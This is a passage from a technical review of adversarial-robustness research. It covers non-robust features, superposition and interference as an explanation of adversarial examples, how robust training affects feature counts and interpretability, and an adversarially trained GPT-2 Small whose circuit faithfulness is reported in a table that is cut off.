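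They trained networks in all three ways, and with ordinary labelled training, on sets of images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. A linear classifier then tried to identify the class from each network's activations. To make the methods comparable, the researchers divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training and 0.141 with diffusion training, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively.

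Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of learning. However, in the non-robust set, the visible part of each image is unrelated to its label. Nothing in training without labels favors the faint perturbation over the visible picture, so a network trained this way might not learn to use the perturbation even if it contained real information about the class.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They made non-robust images from a contrastive network and used them for ordinary labelled training, where the labels indicate which patterns matter. Accuracy was only 22.18%, compared with 41.80% for contrastive training on the same images. Attacks also transferred poorly between the two kinds of learning. An attack based on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.51% to 70.31%. An attack based on a simpler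 version of that objective lowered it to 33.20%, so the poor transfer came partly from details of how contrastive learning works.

These results don't contradict the relabelling experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label. The results suggest that many non-robust features are narrower than the robust ones, and that a network learns them partly because of the task it trains on.

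Springer and colleagues (2021) studied slightly robust image classifiers, which resist only very small perturbations, and found that these networks' features transferred to every standard network they tested. A pattern that affects so many networks is unlikely to be one network's error. Kumano and colleagues report that Springer's group also suspected that robust and non-robust features are entangled, in which case no dataset could separate them cleanly.

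### Learned features that people can't read

The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't exclude features that people can recognise. Suppose every photograph in a collection carried a faint watermark naming its class, which covered 150 pixels and was brighter than its surroundings by 0.1 in each colour channel. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which Ilyas and colleagues used for ImageNet, could replace that name with another class's, so the watermark would be a non-robust feature even though people could read it.

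The non-robust features that researchers have found in real datasets do look like noise, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to see them, or that people can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in a *Distill* comment that networks can learn to classify images from the fine detail alone. People may perceive some of what the networks respond to. In an experiment the philosophical paper describes, people who chose from a list of labels guessed a network's answer more often than chance for most of the adversarial images.

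Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network's answers can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on features people can't recognise.

The control set from their first experiment is the clearest case. To a person, its images are ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of normal test images correctly. The network had learned patterns that identify new images of cats and dogs, though a person would see nothing in the training set that connects the pictures with their labels. A perturbation can likewise reflect something a network has learned from data and still mean nothing to a person.

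## Interference between features that share dimensions

A perturbation can also look like noise because the network's features share dimensions. Features must share when a layer has fewer dimensions than the network has features to represent, and changing one feature then affects the values the network computes for others. In small networks, this interference makes attacks possible, and the weights alone determine what the best attack looks like. Researchers disagree about how much this applies to real image classifiers, and about whether robust networks avoid the problem by representing fewer features.

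### Three features in two dimensions

In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent three features and uses the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$, the layer's activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$, which gives

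$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, v_j^\top v_i .$$

The first term on the right is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from other active features whose directions are not perpendicular to $v_j$.

If only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, then $h = (1, 0)$. The readouts are 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 0.71 for feature 3, even though feature 3 is absent. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readouts are 1, 1 and 1.41, so feature 3 has the strongest readout even though it is still absent.

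Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse, meaning that each one is zero on most inputs. Their networks compress a list of feature activations $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) .$$

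The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so each entry of $W^\top W$ is the inner product of two of them. When most features were active at once, the networks represented only as many features as they had dimensions, all in perpendicular directions. When features were sparse, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. This caused some interference, which rarely did much harm because few features were active together.

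The ReLU and the bias $b$ help remove interference. In the example, a bias of $-0.71$ on feature 3 cancels the false readout that feature 1 causes, but it also lowers a true readout of 1 to 0.29. Placing the three directions 120 degrees apart works better. Every pair then has an inner product of $-0.5$, so one active feature gives readouts of 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, and the network recovers the input exactly. This arrangement still fails when two features are active together, because each lowers the other's readout to 0.5.

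### From interference to attacks

Natural inputs seldom activate the combinations of features that interfere most, but an attacker can choose inputs that do. Elhage and colleagues point out that without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ for a feature contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With superposition, the row has many small nonzero entries, and each lets the attacker change the feature's readout by activating a different feature.

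By the dual-norm identity, an $\ell_2$ change of length $\epsilon$ can shift a readout by up to $\epsilon$ times the length of its row. If $n$ directions of length 1 are spaced evenly in $m$ dimensions, each row has length $\sqrt{n/m}$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attack can shift a readout about 2.2 times as far as it could without superposition, and cause five times the squared error.

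Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with attacks one tenth the length of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They had first tried gradient attacks, but on very sparse data most of the output ReLUs were off, so the gradient contained little of the interference. To avoid this gradient masking, they computed the attacks directly from the rows of $W^\top W$.

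### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues removed the ReLU and turned the task into classification. Each input contains one or more numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. An encoder compresses the input into a vector $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the network then computes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = w_c^\top h$. Because the correct class depends only on the input values, the researchers can recompute it after an attack, which isn't possible with photographs.

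Suppose an attacker wants the network to answer $k$ instead of $j$. The difference between the two logits is

$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top W_e x ,$$

and a change $\delta$ in the input raises it by $\delta^\top g$, where $g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta^\top g$ is at most $\|\delta\|_2 \|g\|_2$, which is at most $\epsilon \|g\|_2$ within the budget. It reaches this limit when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$, so the best perturbation is

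$$\delta^\star = \epsilon \, \frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\|_2} .$$

In a linear bottleneck, applying the encoder's transpose to the difference of the two class vectors gives a vector $g$, which is the gradient of $z_k - z_j$ with respect to the input. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation points along $g$. Since the network is linear, this gradient is constant, so one full-length gradient step finds the best attack.

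The three directions from the earlier example illustrate such an attack. Suppose each class has one input value and the network writes and reads class $c$ along the same direction $v_c$, as the trained networks approximately did. For the input $(1, 0, 0)$, the correct output is class 1. To make the network output class 3, the attacker moves the input along $g = (-0.29, 0.71, 0.29)$. A step of length 0.4 changes the input to $(0.86, 0.35, 0.14)$. Class 1 still has by far the largest input value and class 3 has the smallest, but the logits are now 0.96, 0.45 and 0.99, so the network outputs class 3.

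Most of this perturbation raises the evidence for class 2. This helps the attack produce the answer "class 3" because $v_2$ points partly along $v_3$ and is perpendicular to $v_1$, so the added evidence also raises the logit for class 3 without changing the logit for class 1. If the three directions were perpendicular, the logits would equal the input values, and the attacker could get the answer "class 3" only by changing the input so that class 3 was correct.

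### Removing the superposition

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. The match isn't perfect, probably in part because PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. That gradient is parallel to $g$ when only one wrong class has a substantial probability, but otherwise it combines contributions from several wrong classes.

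These similarities are weak evidence for superposition, though. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of a logit difference, and PGD follows gradients, so the two would agree closely even if no features overlapped. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output left the similarity at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. An attack that estimated gradients from changes in the output gave similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 with a budget of 0.1, which suggests the pattern doesn't depend on access to the gradient.

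Stronger evidence comes from removing the superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget the researchers tried. When there were more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
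|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy was below 100% even though there were no adversarial examples, perhaps because this measure also counts ordinary errors and attacks that change the correct class. Adding classes also makes the task harder because the two classes with the most evidence tend to be closer together. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

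### Why attacks transfer between networks

The formula also gives a reason why an attack on one network might fool another. If a second network has the same feature directions, all rotated by a matrix $Q$, its best perturbation is

$$(Q W_e)^\top (Q w_k - Q w_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q (w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j) ,$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The attack depends only on the inner products between directions, which a rotation doesn't change.

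But having the same number of dimensions is not enough. If the third direction in the example were $(0.71, -0.71)$ instead of $(0.71, 0.71)$, the layer would still have two dimensions and three features. But the best attack from class 1 to class 2 would change from $(-1, 1, 0)$ to $(-1, 1, -1.41)$, so the third input, which the original attack left unchanged, would now change the most.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether shared geometry causes transfer by varying which inputs tended to be active together and comparing networks trained from different random starts. With independent inputs, the networks learned different arrangements of features, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement up to rotation, and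 98% transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data. Learning the same features may not be enough, however. The toy networks all represented the same classes, but attacks rarely transferred between them unless the inner products between the directions were also similar across networks.

### Vision transformers

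To test whether interference shapes attacks on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final logits. For each successful attack, they made two lists with one number per class. The first list contained estimates of how much the perturbation changed each logit, calculated from the logits' input gradients. The second used only the final layer's weights and contained $w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ is the class the attack reached. They then measured the correlation between the two lists, leaving out the entries for $s$ and $t$ because those values follow from the attack's success.

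On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the results depended on the width of the narrow layer:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

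In a network with a narrow layer, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps between the class vectors predicted. The correlation between overlap and logit change also fell as the layer widened on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. It fell with width in a 50-layer residual network too, and that network classified at least 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at every width, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the trend.

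Some of the correlation follows from the geometry. To first order, a perturbation changes the logit of class $c$ by $w_c^\top \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the narrow layer. Both lists are therefore inner products with the same class vectors, one using $\Delta h$ and the other using $w_t - w_s$. A successful attack has to move $h$ at least partly in the direction $w_t - w_s$, so with only two dimensions the lists cannot differ much.

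The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the idea that interference in the final layer makes these networks vulnerable. In the toy networks, adversarial examples disappeared once every class had its own dimension. In the transformers, the attack was nearly as successful with ten dimensions as with two, and the widest network kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack (15%) than the narrowest (20%).

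Stevinson and colleagues use the same column to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of the network's reduced capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. This separates vulnerability from capacity, but also from interference in the final layer, so the weakness of the widest networks must come from somewhere else, possibly interference in earlier layers.

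Superposition can also appear without a layer designed to cause it. In transformers with a 384-dimensional final layer, 29 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variation in activations. Stronger weight decay lowered that number to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Extensive pretraining had the opposite effect on the geometry. When the researchers started from a transformer trained on about 15 million other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class vectors were about equally far apart, in an order that varied between runs. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 tend to arrange their classes alike, apparently because they confuse the same pairs. A network that hardly ever confuses two classes has no such pattern to learn, so shared geometry in the final layer is a less likely explanation of transfer between large pretrained models. The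 researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Whether superposition and robustness control each other

If superposition were a major cause of adversarial examples, making a network more robust should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tried adversarial training on their toy networks and found that it did, but to remove superposition completely they had to use attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector. They were reluctant to say how far superposition explains attacks on real networks, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

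In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the connection between superposition and adversarial examples in both directions. They used toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and attacked them with a single gradient step. To avoid gradient masking, they first added a little noise to the input, as in FGSM with a random start.

Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the features sparser, and the networks became more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when features formed antipodal pairs, meaning two features that point in exactly opposite directions. Changing the sparsity changes the test data as well as the network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. They argue that the change in data should make their result an underestimate, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to use.

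Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. Many robust networks were less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

For real images, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because there is no known way to change superposition directly in a real network. They took 18-layer ImageNet networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes and fitted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to each. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the SAEs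 reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause.

Robust training might also make a layer's activations vary mostly along a few strong directions. An SAE could then reconstruct them more accurately even if the network represented as many overlapping features as before. The ImageNet result therefore shows that robust training changes the activations, and less superposition would explain the change, but the result doesn't measure superposition itself.

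A further experiment compared one-step and multi-step attacks. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 SAE directions, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. Gorton and Lewis suggest that repeated steps better exploit interference that builds up over many layers. But PGD also tends to raise the loss much more than FGSM does, and the resulting unusual activations might switch on more directions whatever the cause of the vulnerability. In either case, the optimal single step in a linear toy network is a poor guide to what a multi-step attack does deep inside a real network.

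### Whether robust training removes the non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis didn't explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network stops representing its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used toy networks of the same size and counted a feature as dropped if its column of $W$ was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. But Elimadi chose this range because the difference was consistent there, so finding it at all four levels adds little evidence.

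A second experiment used data in which the robust features were known in advance. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features.

The choice of amplitudes largely explains this result. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could change all 70 at once by more than half their maximum. Even the whole budget would change a single robust feature by less than a quarter of its maximum. Keeping the non-robust features also does little to reduce the network's error. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so ignoring a non-robust feature adds 1/900 as much error as ignoring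 a robust one. With such a large gap and no features in between, it is unsurprising that the network separates the two groups perfectly.

The attacks do matter, however. At the two highest levels of sparsity, ordinary training on the same data dropped no features, so faintness alone doesn't explain why the adversarially trained network dropped 70. The experiment shows that robust training can remove features that are faint compared with the attack, but not that it removes non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, which can be faint and still be among the most useful for predicting the label. Elimadi's network has no labels, because its task is to reproduce its input, and the paper acknowledges that its two kinds of feature are only an approximation. A better test would use features with a range of amplitudes, especially if some of the faint ones were important to the task.

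Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the network kept. The formula for this interference can't be right as printed. It averages the rows of $W W^\top$ over kept and dropped features, but that matrix has only 20 rows, one for each dimension of the layer, and there are 100 features. The inner products between features are in $W^\top W$. The mistake may be only in the notation, since the two products swap roles if the code stores $W$ transposed.

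Even with the correct matrix, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Elimadi rescaled the feature directions before measuring interference, but a dropped feature has almost no length. Rescaling turns the tiny remainder into a full-sized direction that the network hardly uses, so its overlap with other directions is weak evidence about why the network dropped the feature.

The kept features had a total interference close to $-1$, which Elimadi takes as a sign of antipodal pairs, but other arrangements give the same total. For example, three directions at 120 degrees give $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$. Any set of unit vectors that sums to zero also gives this total, because the vectors other than $v_i$ must sum to $-v_i$, and $v_i^\top(-v_i) = -1$.

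### When robust networks represent more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They estimated the number from how evenly a network uses its SAE directions. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

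$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the four count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, where this measure could be checked against a value computed from the weights, the correlation was 0.94.

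Bereska and colleagues then trained several kinds of network with PGD. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The effect also depended on network size. One-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 hidden units gained features even with ten classes. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew by up to a factor of four. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

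The researchers conclude that adversarial training's effect on the number of features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one with little has to give some up. Some results don't fit this pattern. Mild adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features while stronger training lowered it below the starting value, and they can't explain why.

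This account could reconcile most of the findings. The toy networks that Gorton, Lewis and Elimadi studied have five features for every dimension, so they are short of dimensions and should lose features. The same may be true of an 18-layer network distinguishing 1,000 ImageNet classes, but not of one distinguishing ten.

In their real networks, Gorton and Lewis tested how well a fixed number of directions could describe each input, while Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly the network uses its directions over the whole dataset. Both results could hold for the same network, since a robust network could use few directions for any one image and still use a larger set overall. More features also don't always mean more interference, because twice as many effective features might still fit in a wide layer without overlapping.

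Both measures depend on the SAE, whose size and training affect the estimated number of features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way. They also leave open whether changes in superposition cause changes in robustness. Until researchers can alter superposition in a real network and then attack it, the claim that robust networks hold fewer features is well supported only for small networks with little spare capacity.

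### Predicting an attack from the weights

Where the superposition account applies, it explains how an accurate gradient can mislead a reader. In the three-class example, the gradient for changing the answer from class 1 to class 3 correctly shows that raising the evidence for class 2 has the largest effect. Someone who took this gradient as a picture of class 3 would wrongly conclude that class 3 looks mostly like class 2. The inner products between the feature directions explain the mistake and can be used to predict the attack.

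This account may also help explain why new networks can learn from attacked images with the wrong labels. The attack from class 1 to class 3 follows $(-0.29, 0.71, 0.29)$ and, by symmetry, the attack from class 2 to class 3 follows $(0.71, -0.29, 0.29)$. Their average is $(0.21, 0.21, 0.29)$. Each perturbation consists mostly of evidence for a class other than 3, but averaging partly cancels this interference and leaves the genuine evidence for class 3 as the largest component. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that attacks contain mixtures of useful patterns, but they didn't test it.

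In a deep network, the final layer's weights can help predict which other logits an attack will raise or lower, but not which pixels it will change, because that depends on all the earlier layers. To extend the prediction to those layers, researchers would need to know their feature directions, which have no class labels to identify them.

SAEs are one way to look for these directions. In a preliminary test, Stevinson and colleagues attacked a large vision transformer and passed its activations through an SAE, one layer at a time. The model got every attacked image wrong without the SAE, and with it still got only 1% or 2% right at three of the four layers tested and 11% at the last. The SAE's directions therefore preserve most of what makes the attack work, but the researchers have not yet used them to predict a perturbation.

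## Whether robust training makes a network's internals simpler

A network could represent fewer features and still combine them in a way that nobody can follow, so robust training would have to simplify the computation as well as the features to make a model easier to analyse. For image classifiers, most of the evidence concerns the last hidden layer, where robust networks have features that people can recognise. A 2026 study of a small language model examined the computation itself and found that robust training shrank the part of the network needed for one task, but only when that part had to reproduce the model's behaviour very accurately.

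### Visualising and inverting robust representations

Engstrom and colleagues examined $R(x)$, the activations of the last hidden layer, which the final layer combines into logits. They took two unrelated photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and looked for a change to the first that would give it the same activations as the second:

$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With an ordinary 50-layer network, the altered image had almost the same activations as $x_2$ but usually still looked like $x_1$. With a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, the altered image came to look like $x_2$, even when the search started from random noise or when $x_2$ belonged to a class missing from the training data. The robust network's activations therefore preserve much of what people see in an image.

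The robust network's activations came close to the target's only after changes much larger than those allowed in training. Training on small perturbations had therefore affected the network's behaviour far outside the region that the attacks covered, rather than only preventing matches that need an invisibly small change.

The researchers also visualised single features by changing an image to maximise one component of $R(x)$. This produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, in robust networks, but patterns that people couldn't interpret in ordinary ones. In the robust networks, the same pattern appeared from different starting images, and the test images that activated a component most strongly also contained its pattern.

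When researchers get a readable picture from an ordinary network by penalising unnatural images, it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the penalty. Robust networks give readable pictures without it, so their pictures are better evidence of what activates a component. But each picture shows only one input that activates the component strongly, not how the earlier layers compute the component or how the final layer uses it.

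### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied how the final layer uses these features. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, each class's logit is a weighted sum of 2,048 activations, which is too many to inspect. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and fitted a new final layer with weights $\beta$, adding this penalty to the loss:

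$$\lambda \Big( \tfrac{1-a}{2} \|\beta\|_2^2 + a \|\beta\|_1 \Big) .$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $a$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts. The $\ell_1$ part makes most weights exactly zero, while the $\ell_2$ part lets strongly correlated features enter the model together. With 20 to 30 features per class, the ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%.

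To test whether this helped people, the researchers showed them pictures of five features that a layer used for a class, and their weights, but not the name of the class. People then chose which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original layer. Guessing would give 33%.

This experiment compares sparse layers with dense ones, and the sparsity came from the penalty, so it doesn't show that robust training helps. Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for the example pictures in their main text because the features of ordinary networks are often hard to read.

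Their accuracy figures suggest that robust networks combine their features in a less simple way. The robust network's features were easier to recognise, but its decisions depended on more of them. When the sparse layer could use only the ten features with the largest weights, accuracy fell from 72.24% to 69.78% for the ordinary network and from 59.99% to 45.82% for the robust one. With the original dense layers, the same limit reduced accuracy from 74.03% to 58.46% for the ordinary network and from 61.23% to 28.99% for the robust one.

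### Casper's case for robust training

In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the broader argument that more robust networks are more interpretable, and vice versa. He called features that are neither robust nor interpretable "kind of the enemy of interpretability". He also thought that AI safety researchers spent too much effort on analysing finished networks and too little on training networks that would be easier to analyse. He suggested combining adversarial training with other methods, such as sparse architectures and training that makes neurons less likely to respond to several unrelated things.

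Filan objected that a pattern can look random and still have an intuitive explanation, as when a theorem explains a puzzling regularity in mathematics. Casper agreed that researchers might understand non-robust features this way, though they would need a different vocabulary and probably a lot of automation. Filan also objected that networks perform well because training does not restrict their structure, so imposing a structure may make them worse. Casper expected some loss of performance, as in adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and thought researchers should look for the methods that give the most interpretability for the least loss.

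Robustness and interpretability could also be separate effects of a common cause. Adversarial training regularises a network, meaning it restricts what the network can learn, and other restrictions might make a network easier to interpret without making it robust. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare adversarial training with another restriction of similar strength.

Casper doubted that superposition explains adversarial examples. He expected narrow layers to pack features more densely, yet deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. A reader replied that two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape.

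*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* linked robust training to less superposition, but Bereska and colleagues found that it can add features in networks with spare capacity. However, the number of features doesn't measure how hard a network is to understand. In August 2026, Elimadi described it as an open question whether less superposition makes real robust models meaningfully easier to interpret.

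### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

A month later, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reported a test on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first replaces each token with a vector called an embedding.

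Elimadi started from the published weights and trained two versions on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard version minimised the usual loss for predicting the next token. The robust version minimised

$$(1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{adv}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Text can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the attack changed the embeddings. It could move each token's embedding by up to 10% of the average embedding length, using ten gradient steps. Elimadi also trained five other robust versions with smaller budgets or a smaller $\alpha$. The main comparison uses the version whose loss rose least under attack.

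This design compares two modifications of a calculation that GPT-2 had already learned. Elimadi first tried training from scratch, but the standard model was right only 55.4% of the time on the main task, compared with 99.7% for the published model. A version trained from scratch on one-step attacks had a loss of 1.20 under the attack used in training and 24.70 under the ten-step attack, which shows that catastrophic overfitting, known from image classifiers, can also affect language models.

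### One step against ten

To check for gradient masking, Elimadi compared a one-step attack with the ten-step attack on text that neither version had trained on. Ten steps raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 and the robust model's by 0.362. The losses after one step and after ten differed by 0.907 for the standard model and 0.041 for the robust one. If ten steps raised the loss more than one step in both models, one step raised it by 0.735 in the standard model and 0.321 in the robust one.

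A single step therefore achieved about 45% of the ten-step increase in the standard model and 89% in the robust one. In the other five robust versions, the share was between 77% and 86%. One step still did less than half as much damage to the robust model as to the standard one, so judging local linearity by single-step damage would wrongly rank the standard model as more linear.

These shares measure linearity only approximately. The cross-entropy is itself curved, and this affects the standard model more because the attack raises its loss further. Elimadi doesn't report the length of the single step. The step probably used most of the budget, since if the robust model's loss were linear, a step of a quarter of the budget would produce only about a quarter of the increase.

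### Easier activations to compress

The main task is indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the next word should be "Anna", the name that appears only once. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The standard version was right on 99.6% of 1,000 prompts and the robust one on 99.4%, so Elimadi could compare how they do the task without a large difference in accuracy.

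Two of the study's three measures concern activations. For the first, Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each version's activations at the same point, about two thirds of the way through the network. Each SAE had 12,288 directions and used an average of 32 per token. The robust model's SAE had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error, 1.1293 compared with 1.1601. This difference was small but consistent across three training runs of each SAE, and it was about 12% when the activation vectors were all the same length.

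The second measure is the number of SAE features that are active at the names or the final token in any of the prompts. This fell from 1,612 in the standard model to 1,196 in the robust one. Elimadi also estimated each feature's effect on the score. In the standard model, the 343 features with the largest effects accounted for 90% of the total, compared with 276 in the robust model. These are similar shares of the active features (21% and 23%), so the robust model had fewer features to inspect, but the effect was not more concentrated among them.

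An SAE's results depend partly on its own training, so Elimadi added a measure that doesn't use one. It fits a curve to the variances of the activations along their main directions, ordered from largest to smallest, with the $i$-th variance proportional to $i^{-a}$. A larger exponent $a$ means that the variance falls off faster. Averaged over the layers, $a$ rose from 0.923 to 0.987.

This confirms that the robust model's activations are easier to compress. But the exponent also suggests that more of their variation lies along a few directions, which could make a sparse autoencoder more accurate even if superposition has not decreased.

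### How to find a circuit

The third measure is the size of the circuit for the task. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's vector separately. These components pass their outputs to later ones through 32,491 connections, called edges. A circuit keeps some of these edges and removes the influence of the rest.

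To decide which edges matter, Elimadi paired each prompt with a corrupted copy in which the two names trade places, so that the right answer also changes. One could replace the value on a single edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, measure how much the score changes, and repeat this for all 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching estimates all these changes at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

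$$s_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u)^\top \nabla_v Y ,$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v Y$ is the gradient of the score $Y$ with respect to the input of $v$. This is the same first-order approximation that FGSM uses, applied inside the network. Because the change from one prompt to the other is large, Elimadi used a variant that combines gradients from five points between the two prompts.

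The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest estimates, positive or negative. These keep their original values, while all the others take their values from the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{corrupted})} .$$

Suppose the whole model scores "Anna" 3 higher than "Tom" on the original prompt and 3 lower on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores "Anna" 2.4 higher on the original prompt has a faithfulness of $(2.4 + 3)/6 = 0.9$. A circuit that scores the names equally has a faithfulness of 0.5, so a faithfulness of 0.7 is only 0.2 higher than that of a circuit that doesn't distinguish them.

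### Circuit size at different levels of faithfulness

Elimadi measured the faithfulness of circuits of various sizes on 200 prompts:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
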